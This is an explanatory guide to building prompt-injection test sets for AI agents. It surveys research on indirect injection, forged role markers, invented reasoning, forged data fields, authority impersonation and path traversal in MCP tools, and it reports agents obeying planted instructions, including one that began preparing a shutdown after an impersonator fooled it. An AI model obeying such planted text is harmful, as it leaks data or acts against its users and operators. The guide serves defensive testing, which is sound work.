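# Prompt-injection test sets for AI agents: building them, keeping ordinary tasks working, and deciding what to publish

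## How prompt injection reaches an agent, and what a test case contains

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions that neither its user nor its operator (the company or developer running the software) authorised. A model that can only write replies may do no more than give a bad reply, but if it can also send email, move money or run programs, the attacker may get it to do those things. Developers therefore try the attack on their own systems first, by planting hostile instructions where the model will read them and checking what it does. An attack corpus is an organised collection of such tests, with the environments they run in and the checks used to decide whether each attack worked.

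### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, file access or a browser. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools and lets it act with some discretion.

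Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a loop in which the model requests tools and the developer's application runs them. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The application runs the tool and sends the conversation so far, with the tool's output, back to the model. The model then makes another call or writes its final answer. An agent that summarises an inbox might go round this loop once to list the messages and once more for each message it opens.

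An attacker can exploit each turn of the loop. Everything a tool returns, including text a stranger wrote, becomes part of the model's input, and the application normally runs whatever tool call the model makes next.

### One stream of text

The operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the content that tools retrieve all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain that developers try to keep these sources apart with role tags, which mark each stretch of the sequence with a role such as system, user or tool output. The model is supposed to give each role a different authority, and it should treat tool output as information, never as commands. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and the model has to learn to follow them.

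Developers have largely solved a comparable problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token and have no inherent separation between data and instructions. On this view, developers can make prompt injection rarer and less damaging but may never eliminate it.

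Ye and colleagues looked for that line inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With correct tags, the classifier assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. The style of the text determined the result, and the tags had almost no effect.

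One conversation is weak evidence, but the same measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. A separate experiment supports the idea that this confusion helps cause the attacks to succeed. The researchers planted fake reasoning written in the target model's style, then had another model rephrase the same argument without that style. The rephrasing reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

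### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

An injection is direct if someone types it to the model and indirect if someone places it in content the model reads. For example, a customer attempts a direct injection by telling a shop's support agent to grant a refund the shop's rules forbid. The taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute that houses CAISI, separates the two by attacker. The system's main user carries out a direct injection, while a third party carries out an indirect one, often with the main user as the victim.

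*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) lists several places where third parties can plant instructions, including web pages and social media posts that a search might retrieve, code in public repositories, and emails sent straight to the victim. The text can be invisible to a human reader, embedded in an image, or delivered in stages, with a short first instruction that tells the model to fetch a longer one. The paper also describes a user who copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing the instruction inside. This case straddles the definitions because the user enters an instruction that someone else wrote.

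A jailbreak persuades a model to break its own safety rules, for example by producing instructions for a weapon. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and specialists have disagreed about where the boundary lies. Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the name "prompt injection", insists that the two are different. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which an attack is a prompt injection only if the application joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety filters built into the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The 2025 edition places both under the broader heading of direct prompting attacks.

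This distinction matters when building tests. A request to forward a payroll file contains nothing objectionable, and a finance manager might make it every month. It becomes an attack because of who is asking. A model can be very good at refusing dangerous requests and still forward the file, so a set of jailbreaks is a poor substitute for a set of injections.

### From demonstrations to a test set

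*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) was an early study of direct injection. It used simple handwritten inputs to test GPT-3 for goal hijacking, which diverts the model to a different task, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its instructions. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form the following year and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built around GPT-4. These demonstrations showed that an attack could work but did not measure how often.

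*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test set for agents. It has 17 user cases, each with its own tool for fetching outside content such as product reviews, shared notes or emails. It also has 62 attacker cases, each with its own tool for doing harm. Pairing every user case with every attacker case gave 1,054 tests. In 30 attacker cases, the attacker wants the agent to harm the user directly, for instance by transferring money or unlocking a door. In the other 32, the attacker wants the agent to find private data and send it to them.

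Its scores are now out of date, but later test sets still use most of its components. Against GPT-4 prompted to act as an agent, 24% of the attacks succeeded, rising to 47% when they began with a fixed instruction to disregard earlier instructions. Against a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use, about 7% succeeded with or without that opening line.

### One test case, taken apart

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox with eight unread messages, one of which is hostile. A placeholder replaces the payload.

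| Part | In the inbox case |
|---|---|
| User task | Summarise the unread messages |
| Environment | A simulated mailbox with eight messages, a folder with a dummy payroll file, and tools to read mail, open files and send mail |
| Injection point | The body of the eighth message |
| Payload | [instruction to send the payroll file to the attacker] |
| Attacker's goal | The payroll file goes to the attacker's address |
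| Success check | The log contains a send-mail call with the attacker's address as recipient and the payroll file attached |

A test case lists the user task and the attacker's goal separately, a practice that *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) traces to early frameworks such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls the pair a "hijacking scenario" and uses it as the basic unit. Listing them separately lets a tester record, from one run, whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. An agent may write an excellent summary and also send the file, which is the outcome a real user would be least likely to notice.

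The user task also has to lead the agent to the payload. If the payload is in the eighth message and the agent stops after five, it passes the test without having seen the attack. Zhan and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the agent had already made the right tool call and handing it the poisoned result. This makes a test easy to run and repeat, but it leaves out anything the agent might have done before reaching the payload. Their attacks also had at most two steps, and the attacker's instruction was the only text in its field.

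An injection point should be somewhere an attacker could write text, such as the body of a product review rather than its star rating. The choice affects the result. In InjecAgent, the user case had a stronger association with attack success than the attacker case did: 0.28 against 0.18 for direct harm, and 0.31 against 0.20 for data theft, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Attacks succeeded more often in fields that can hold almost anything, such as the text of a social media post, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. Zhan and colleagues suggest that an instruction blends in more easily in fields that normally hold free text. Results from a corpus that puts every payload in an email body may therefore be a poor guide to attacks through calendar entries.

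The payload is the exact text of the injection, and the attacker's goal is what that text is meant to achieve. A tester can try many payloads for one goal, and the wording can make an attack more or less likely to succeed. Adding the same opening line to each payload roughly doubled GPT-4's failures but cut those of Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the same period, from 11.4% to 3.4%. The researchers guessed that the phrase was so familiar that it made Claude 2 more cautious.

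The last part of a test case is the success check, which must not count an attack as successful when the agent describes it without obeying it. In the inbox case, a faithful summary may well report that the eighth message asks for the payroll file. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses a string match that counts a success only if the attacker's target appears in the arguments of a real tool call, not just in the reply. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), a second language model reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent acted on the hostile content or merely read it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also uses a judging model, which receives the user task, the attacker's goal, the injected text, the tool calls that would fulfil the goal, and the agent's response.

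The check in the table would miss an agent that pasted the payroll figures into the body of an email instead of attaching the file. A judging model could catch that, but it can also make mistakes.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the attacker's goal is achieved. For $N$ trials,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ passes the success check and 0 if it does not. If a tester runs the inbox case 40 times and the agent sends the file in 6 of them, the rate is 6/40, or 15%. The trials can equally be single runs of many different cases, as in most published test sets.

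The numerator and denominator both depend on the tester's decisions. Suppose that in 10 of the 40 runs the model produced garbled output and never made a usable tool call. Leaving those runs out raises the rate from 6/40, or 15%, to 6/30, or 20%. Zhan and colleagues reported both versions but preferred the one that counts only valid outputs, because failing to produce a usable tool call is not the same as resisting an attack.

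The numerator depends on how much of the goal the agent must complete. Suppose the agent opened the payroll file in 10 of 40 runs but sent it in only 6. Counting every run in which it opened the file gives 25%, while counting only those in which it sent the file gives 15%. The gap was small for the prompted GPT-4 in InjecAgent, which took the first step in 32.7% of the data-theft cases and went on to send the data in 97.7% of those.

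### How testing can harm legitimate work

A test that sends real emails or updates real records can do damage. If the inbox case ran on a live mailbox with a real payroll file, a successful attack would be a data breach. Testers therefore use simulated tools or isolate the agent. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test set for agents that manage computer networks, every tool is a mock that records the agent's call and changes no equipment. When CAISI tested whether an attacker could make an agent download and run an untrusted program, it gave the agent a command line inside a container, an isolated environment standing in for the user's computer. Each run in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) starts from a fresh copy of the environment, so a file deleted in one trial is back for the next. Mock tools make a test somewhat less realistic, since testers can see which action the agent chose but not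 what that action would have done to a working system.

The other harm comes later, from the defences that testing encourages. A developer who watches only the attack success rate can bring it to zero in the inbox case by forbidding the agent to send mail once it has read a message from outside the company. That rule also stops the agent from answering a supplier who wants to confirm a delivery. David C recommends a similar rule, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. This is sound security, but it blocks every legitimate task that needs both the outsider's text and the privileged tool. A milder defence against direct attacks, paraphrasing a user's input before the model reads it, may also make the model perform worse, according to NIST.

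A false rejection is a legitimate action or input that a defence blocks, and testers can find one only by including legitimate work in the test. For each model, NetInjectBench includes 80 attacks and 10 approved network changes that a defence should allow. With only 10 approved changes, wrongly blocking one raises that model's false-rejection rate by ten percentage points. The study tested three of its defences only on the attacks, so it did not measure how much they disrupt ordinary work.

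## Attacks that pretend to come from an administrator or the system

An attacker who wants a payroll file can ask the agent for it in an email. A more careful attacker makes the request appear to come from a source entitled to make it, such as an IT administrator, the user, or the agent itself at an earlier step. These attacks work by exploiting the fact that developers deliberately build models to follow some sources more readily than others.

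### How models rank instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI researchers introduced the idea in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that ranks the model provider's system message highest, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the same framework the chain of command.

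Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. Write $\mathcal{B}_0$ for every response the model could give, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ for those that the $i$-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the top. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this leaves at least one response} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for a reply in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it answers in French without revealing the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the two instructions conflict, so the model ignores the user's request.

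This rule alone would not stop the inbox attack. The operator may never have forbidden sending files, and the instruction to send the payroll file does not conflict with the instruction to summarise eight messages, because an agent can do both. Developers need a stronger rule that gives tool output no authority. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), places tool output in that bottom tier when it summarises several vendors' policies, along with web pages, uploaded files and text that a user quotes.

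The application can identify the source of each piece of text because it fetched the text, but a model may rely more on the text's style than on its role tag. When Ye and colleagues tagged real user messages as tool output, their classifier still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text across four open-weight models.

### Claims in plain words

In the simplest payload, the attacker claims to be an administrator or a compliance team, or announces a new policy. This tests whether a model gives weight to a claim it cannot check. Ye and colleagues paired one command to upload a file with 212 different introductions, then ranked the introductions by how strongly the model represented the command as user text. Introductions that simply declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%.

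Claiming more authority does not always make an attack more effective. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence that adjusts a model's internal activations, compared four levels of claimed authority. gpt-oss-20b complied more as the claims grew stronger, but Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air complied most at a level below the strongest. A test set that includes only the strongest claims could therefore make some models look safer than they are.

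The effect of claiming authority is also easy to overstate. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, planted a forged system notice in the stored memory of a file-management agent. The notice ordered the agent to delete files that a genuine record told it to keep. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in every trial, compared with 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively, without the forged authority. But when Leong replaced the notice with a casual request that gave a reason and claimed no authority, all ten model endpoints in that experiment carried it out. Much of the problem was that the models readily acted on anything in memory. The problem largely disappeared when the system prompt gave the agent read-only access and prohibited deletion.

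### Imitated role markers

Every chat model has its own template of role tags. An attacker can copy these tags into a web page or an email, so that part of a tool's output looks like a new message from the user or the system. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured the effect on six open-weight models. They also tested invented conversations in which the user appears to have already discussed and approved the attacker's request. GPT-4.1 wrote these seven-turn conversations, and each arrived in a single tool output.

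Because they tested each kind of content with and without forged markers, the two effects can be separated. These are the average attack success rates:

| Payload | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| Invented conversation | 7.7% | 52.3% | 20.0% | 39.0% |

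The markers raised the average in every comparison. The invented conversation helped less consistently. In plain text, it halved the success rate on InjecAgent but roughly quadrupled it on AgentDojo.

The averages hide large differences between models. On InjecAgent, forged markers raised the attack success rate from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Grok-2's template has only a light separator between roles, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this leaves an attacker less to imitate.

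An application can remove anything that matches a known marker before the model sees it. But when the researchers made small random changes to the markers, the attacks still worked better than their plain-text versions on all three models tested. A test set therefore needs exact copies of the reserved markers, to test whether the application neutralises them, and approximate copies, to test how the model responds to what gets through.

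*When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which the application itself puts untrusted text under a privileged label. The better a model has been trained to follow text with that label, the more influence the mislabelled text has.

### Invented reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act and rely on it to choose the next step. An attacker can forge a passage in the same style which concludes that the agent should carry out the attack. Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent that had a command line and a local file of secrets and was asked to summarise a web page. The page contained a fake user command to upload the file. On its own, the command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on all the models.

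The quality of the argument hardly mattered. In a related chat experiment, the researchers gave some models absurd justifications, such as that a harmful request was allowed because of the colour of the user's shirt. These worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. The models seem to have accepted the conclusion because the passage resembled their own reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that rewriting the passage in a different style removed most of the effect.

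### Forged data fields

Some forgeries contain no command to override anything. An email tool returns each message as a record in which the mail service fills in the sender's address but the sender writes the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that exploits this mixture. The attacker writes body text laid out like a second record, with a trusted colleague's address in its sender field. An ordinary program would treat all of it as body text, but a language model may interpret the record as two emails, one of them from the colleague.

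A false attribution can lead an agent to cause harm while following the user's own instruction. For example, a developer might tell a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. An attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment from the maintainer, recommending a harmful command. The agent does what the developer asked, but it attributes the attacker's command to the maintainer. This attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three asked the user to approve the command first, but the explanation they displayed repeated the false attribution.

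Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in AgentDojo on an agent built on GPT-5.2 with no added defence. The 935 existing attacks that rely on injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while 108 new attacks with forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, since AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024 and developers have had time to train against them. Even so, a team that ran only the older attacks would have concluded that this agent was nearly immune.

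Defences that look for hostile instructions do poorly against these attacks, which may not contain any. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector, caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 forgeries. A second defence, which used a model to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, flagged 14 of the forgeries, but only one for the right reason. Adding an unpredictable code to each genuine field name reduced the attack success rate to 28.7% and lowered the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 83.3%. The strictest defence tracked the origin of every piece of data and stopped all the attacks, but it cut task completion to 36.5%.

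These attacks also need a different success check. The agent makes the kind of tool call the user wanted, so searching for unrelated actions won't detect the attack. The check has to compare the value the agent used, such as an author or account number, with the true value in the environment.

Two related cases involve no forged record. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a design for secure agents, describes an agent that follows the user's plan exactly but sends a payment to a bank account chosen by the attacker. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester on Discord changed their display name, a genuine field that anyone could edit, to match that of an agent's owner. The agent checked the account's user ID and caught the deception in the channel where they had been talking. But in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier exchange, it accepted the name and began preparing to shut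 the system down.

### The competition's ranking of 27 strategies

In a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used language models to label the strategies in each attempt and then ranked 27 strategies by success rate.

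| Success rate | Strategies |
|---|---|
| 4.3% | Fake reasoning (13,878) |
| 4.1% | Requests to disable critical thinking (13,494) |
| 4.0% | Reward and punishment (6,575); fake delimiters (56,603) |
| 3.9% | Dictating the agent's reply (28,764) |
| 3.8% | Supplying a ready-made tool call (22,712) |
| 3.7% | Simulation or game (9,263); fake conversation turns (56,909); harmful command chained to harmless ones (12,122); forged tool output (38,100); fake error and recovery steps (14,279) |
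| 3.6% | Fake system prompt (81,879) |
| 3.5% | Repetition (2,297); claimed justification (138,511); fake endorsements (15,137) |
| 3.4% | Encoded or hidden text (24,829); open demands to break rules (50,086); legitimate-looking surroundings (103,305); impersonating an authority or the user (111,270) |
| 3.3% | New persona (13,783); urgency (64,244) |
| 3.2% | Conditional triggers (10,072) |
| 3.1% | Presenting the action as necessary for the user's goal (41,416) |
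| 3.0% | Demands for silence (119,485) |
| 1.9% | Redefined words (34,273); other languages (1,550) |
| 1.6% | Emotional appeals (1,152) |

Imitations of authority appear throughout the upper and middle rows, but the table does not show which strategies work best. Each attempt used about four strategies, and a successful attempt counted as a success for all of them. If people who wrote fake reasoning usually added a threat, threats would score almost as well as fake reasoning even if they had no effect. Attacks outside the competition also mix techniques. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of attacks from public datasets and found that most combined several.

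Participants also chose their own targets, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Success rates varied far more between models than between strategies, from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A strategy could therefore rank high because skilled participants preferred it or because participants happened to use it on more vulnerable models.

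Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. Even if every attempt were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 4.0% for reward and punishment would be about half a percentage point, enough to cover the 4.3% for fake reasoning. Many attempts came from the same people, so the real uncertainty is larger. The order also changed when the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks across 15 models. Ready-made tool calls, fake delimiters and fake conversation turns then ranked highest, at around 30%, with fake reasoning at 27%.

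Ye and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that fake reasoning itself has an effect, because they added it to a fixed command and compared the results. They also tested models that reason before answering, whereas most of the competition's models ran with reasoning switched off.

### Training models to respect the hierarchy

Guo and colleagues tried to strengthen GPT-5-Mini's tendency to follow instructions from higher-ranking roles over those from lower-ranking ones. Each training task has an instruction from a high-ranking role, such as a rule to keep a password secret, and a short program that checks whether the reply obeys it. A second model writes a conflicting message from a lower-ranking role, tries it on GPT-5-Mini and revises it. GPT-5-Mini earns a reward when it obeys the higher-ranking instruction.

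Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also improved against a type of fake system message that was deliberately left out of its training. Human attackers who could revise their attempts succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the new one.

Results on prompt injection were less even. The score rose from 44% to 100% on an internal test, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public one. The finished model was still vulnerable despite its perfect score. When the researchers trained another model to attack it on their hierarchy tasks, the attacker's success rate rose as training went on.

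A model can also learn the wrong rule, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. To counter this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the average score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Better training still leaves a gap because the hierarchy ranks whole messages. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix a few role labels during training, while a single message can contain several instructions. For example, a tool may return a maintainer's comment and a stranger's comment under one label. The hierarchy also offers little protection against forged data fields, because the real field and the forged one are both in tool output.

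*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared instruction hierarchies with five levels and three levels and found a trade-off between generality and specialisation, with neither clearly better.

### A matched pair

A tester can put the same words in two places to find out whether an agent responds to the source of an instruction or only to its wording. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise a contract in a shared folder. The words being tested are an administrator's notice that a new policy requires a copy of every summary to go to the audit mailbox, which is a dummy that the tester controls.

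| | Forged notice | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside the contract file, which a tool retrieves | In the operator's system prompt |
| Correct behaviour | Summarise the contract and send nothing | Summarise the contract and send the copy |
| Check | The log has no send-mail call to the audit mailbox | The log has a send-mail call to the audit mailbox containing the summary |

An agent that sends the copy in both cases follows the wording wherever it appears, while one that never sends it rejects the wording even when it comes from its operator. A test set containing only attacks would give the second agent a perfect score.

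Leong's result suggests adding a third case, in which the file contains a casual request for the same copy with no mention of an administrator. Suppose that in 50 runs of each case the agent sends the copy 48 times for the operator, 10 times for the forged notice and 9 times for the casual request. The claim of authority made almost no difference, and the weakness is that the agent sometimes obeys requests it finds in files. If the casual request had worked only once, the claim of authority would be the more likely reason the forged notice worked.

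In all three cases, the user asks only for a summary. If the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in the file, that would have given them some authority. *CounterSteer* treats that situation as a separate problem, and a tester should score it separately too.

The tester also needs to inspect the exact input that reached the model. Some applications might copy retrieved files into the system prompt, which would label the forged notice as the operator's. That is a fault in the application. Position can also affect the result, because the system prompt comes first and the file comes later. Ye and colleagues found that the internal signal marking text as the system's grew weaker further into the input, and that inserting system tags did not restore it. The tester could run the operator's case twice, with the notice at the beginning and then at the end of a long system prompt, to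 see whether the agent misses a genuine instruction because of its position.

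## Path traversal and other attacks on tool arguments

A forged notice does damage only when it changes a tool call. The attacker may not need an unusual tool, because changing an argument to an ordinary one can be enough. For example, an agent that routinely reads files can leak a password if one of the paths it requests points to the wrong file.

### How a path leaves its folder

Path traversal is a file request that leads outside the folder a program should stay in. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers two forms. A relative path can leave the folder by using "..", which means "go up one folder". An absolute path starts from the top of the file system and may bypass the permitted folder. The flaw is much older than language models, and the entry cites a 2002 programming book that discusses it. The entry also lists the flaw as often prevalent in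 AI products.

Agents bring this flaw back because the model writes the path. In an ordinary program, the developer fixes many paths in the code and can distrust the ones that users type. An agent's model composes a path for each call, often after reading text from strangers. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who writes out a complete tool call in the format the application recognises, then asks the model to repeat it. The application treats the copy as a request and runs it. This attack worked on all six agent frameworks tested. The paper concludes that a tool should never trust an argument just because a model wrote it in the correct format.

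### Checking where a path leads

Suppose an agent may read only the files in `/work/project`, and it requests `../../secrets.txt`. The first `..` leads up to `/work`, and the second leads to `/`, the top of the file system. The path therefore resolves to `/secrets.txt`, and the tool must refuse it. The request `../project/readme.md` goes up to `/work` and back down, so it resolves to `/work/project/readme.md`, which the tool must allow.

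The table compares the correct answers with the results of two simple checks. The first rejects any path containing "..". The second resolves the ".." steps and allows any result that begins with the characters `/work/project`. In the last row, `shared` is a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another location, here `/home/finance`.

| Requested path | Where it leads | Correct answer | Ban on ".." | Opening characters |
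|---|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/work/project/notes.txt` | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `../../secrets.txt` | `/secrets.txt` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `../project/readme.md` | `/work/project/readme.md` | Allow | Refuse (wrong) | Allow |
| `/secrets.txt` | `/secrets.txt` | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Refuse |
| `../project-old/plan.txt` | `/work/project-old/plan.txt` | Refuse | Refuse | Allow (wrong) |
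| `shared/pay.txt` | `/home/finance/pay.txt` | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) |

The ban on ".." blocks a legitimate file and still lets two outside files through. Deleting the forbidden characters instead of refusing the request is no safer. MITRE warns that some systems accept other folder separators, and that the characters left after a deletion can form a new forbidden sequence.

A reliable check resolves the whole path, including symbolic links, and then compares it with the permitted folder one folder name at a time. This gives the correct answer in all six rows. If users need the finance files, the developer can add that folder to the permitted list.

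### Patched flaws in MCP servers

Developers of widely used tools have made these mistakes. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A developer packages tools in an MCP server, and any compatible application can list the server's tools and call them. The project also publishes reference servers for common jobs, such as reading files.

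The reference filesystem server made both mistakes in the table's last column. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that the server could give access to unintended files if the start of their path matched a permitted folder. A companion advisory, OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), reports that symbolic links inside permitted folders could also give access to unintended files. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws.

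The order in which a server checks a path and resolves its symbolic links also matters. *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a third-party file server that checked the path first. The function that read the file then followed the links automatically, so the server could approve one location and read from another.

The reference server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code, had a simpler fault. It had a setting meant to confine it to one repository, or project folder, but it did not check that the paths in later tool calls were inside that repository. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the fixed server resolves both the repository path and the requested path, including any symbolic links, and compares them before running any Git command.

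Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports that an attacker could exploit this flaw through indirect prompt injection. It also describes two other flaws in the same server, and reports that attackers could run their own code if the agent also had a filesystem server. A tester who examined each server alone could miss that combination.

The repaired Git server still had a gap. A folder inside the permitted repository could contain a small Git file pointing to another repository, which tool calls could then read and change. Version 2026.10.28 closed this gap (rulestack, 2026, *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out*). The folder's path is legitimate, so a check on the path alone would approve it. The check also has to cover any pointers the tool follows after opening the folder.

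According to the same post, the project's suggested configuration does not specify a server version, so two testers with identical settings could be running different code. The post also mentions that a recent change to the filesystem server broke something that had worked. Testers therefore have good reason to record the exact version and to keep running old cases after a fix.

In a larger search for such flaws, Ananto and colleagues sent hostile arguments to the tools of 273 open-source MCP servers. They found 253 reproducible bugs in 118 of the servers (43%), including 64 cases of path traversal. That percentage may not hold for MCP servers in general, because the sample left out servers that the researchers couldn't build or that needed passwords or outside services they didn't have.

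A tool that opens the wrong file usually returns normally, so a test that only detects crashes will miss the flaw. Where the researchers could observe a tool's code as it ran, they recorded the files it opened, resolved their paths and checked whether they were inside the permitted folder. For other tools, they mainly checked whether the tool accepted input that its description implied it should reject. A person then reviewed the 508 candidate bugs, rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates.

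### Proposed calls and executed calls

That study tested the tools, but not whether an attacker could get a model to send the hostile arguments. A test of a whole agent has to score separately whether the model proposed the call and whether the tool executed it. The model proposes a call when it writes the request, and the tool executes it when it opens the file, runs the query or sends the message. The application or the tool can refuse a call after the model proposes it.

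In an invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise `readme.md`, which contains an instruction to open a file outside the project. That file is a dummy containing a harmless marker. A tester runs two agents 50 times each.

| Agent | Calls proposed | Calls executed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, with a tool that checks resolved paths | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B, with a tool that has no check | 2 | 2 | 4% |

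Model A's agent has the better attack success rate, but Model A itself obeyed the attacker ten times as often. If each run proposes the call at most once, then

$$P(\text{executed}) = P(\text{proposed}) \times P(\text{executed} \mid \text{proposed})$$

For Model A, this is 0.40 × 0 = 0, and the rate is zero only because of the tool's check. If a developer later connected Model A to a tool without one, the expected rate would be 40%.

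The example provides little evidence about Model B's tool, which received only two hostile calls. A tester can get more by sending the hostile path directly to the tool, without a model. A path check normally gives the same result every time, so one call per path is usually enough, whereas a model needs repeated runs. The test should also include `../project/readme.md` as a hard negative, a harmless input that resembles an attack.

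An attacker also may not be able to reach a tool's flaw through a model. Ananto and colleagues ran another system, VIPER-MCP, on the same 273 servers. It traces how arguments flow through a tool's code, then has an agent try to trigger each suspected flaw. The tracing flagged 48 servers, and the agent confirmed exploits in 11. Some of the other 37 may have been false alarms, so the difference does not measure how well models resist these attacks.

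An attack may continue after the application refuses a tool call. The application normally returns the error to the model, which might try another path or read the same file from the command line. The tester should keep checking until the run ends and record each argument both as the model wrote it and as the application resolved it. A later section covers how to score attacks from those arguments.

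### Database queries and recipients' addresses

Paths, web addresses and database queries can all reach a tool as plain text, but each needs its own check. The application has to work out what the argument refers to before deciding whether to allow it.

Suppose a support agent is allowed to look up the current customer's orders, and the model supplies only a customer number to a parameterised query. The number cannot be run as a command, but the model can still supply another customer's number. The application has to check that the number belongs to the logged-in customer.

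If the model writes the whole query, parameterisation no longer helps, because the command comes from the model. Banning words such as DELETE repeats the mistake of banning "..", since it would block a search for messages in which customers wrote "please delete my account". The application should instead work out which records the query would read or change. It can also run the query from a database account that can read only those records, which limits the damage if the check fails. MITRE also recommends giving code the lowest privileges it needs, and notes that database applications rarely need administrator privileges.

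A recipient can be an address-book name or a mailing list, so the application should expand it into the final addresses before checking them. A list with an internal name may include an outside contractor. Checking whether an address contains the company's name is as unreliable as comparing the opening characters of a path, because a stranger can register a domain that contains the name.

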